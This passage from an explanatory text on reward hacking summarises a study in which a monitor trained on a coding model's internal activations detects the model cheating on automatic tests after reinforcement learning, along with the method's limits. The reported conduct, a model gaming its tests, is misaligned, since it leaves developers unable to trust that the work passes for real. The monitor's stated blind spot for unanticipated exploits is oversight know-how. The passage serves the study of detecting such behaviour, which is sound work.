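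Another approach is to monitor the language model instead of the reward model. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, built a monitor for a 20-billion-parameter coding model. They had a second model write examples of honest solutions and of tricks that fool the automatic tests. They fed these examples to the coding model before reinforcement learning, when it hardly ever cheated, and trained the monitor on its internal activations. Reinforcement learning then made cheating frequent. Among 553 responses, the monitor flagged every one that cheated, without retraining, and raised 14 false alarms. Ten of the responses behind those false alarms contained passages about exploiting the tests.

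Ustaomeroglu and Qu also optimised against the monitor by using it to guide reinforcement learning, and cheating stayed near zero even when they doubled the length of training. Such a monitor can catch an exploit that every plausible reward model scores highly, because its training examples add information that the comparisons lack. But Ustaomeroglu and Qu had to know in advance which tricks to put in those examples, and they tested the method in only one coding environment. Developers still need fresh labels for optimised responses to catch exploits that nobody has anticipated.
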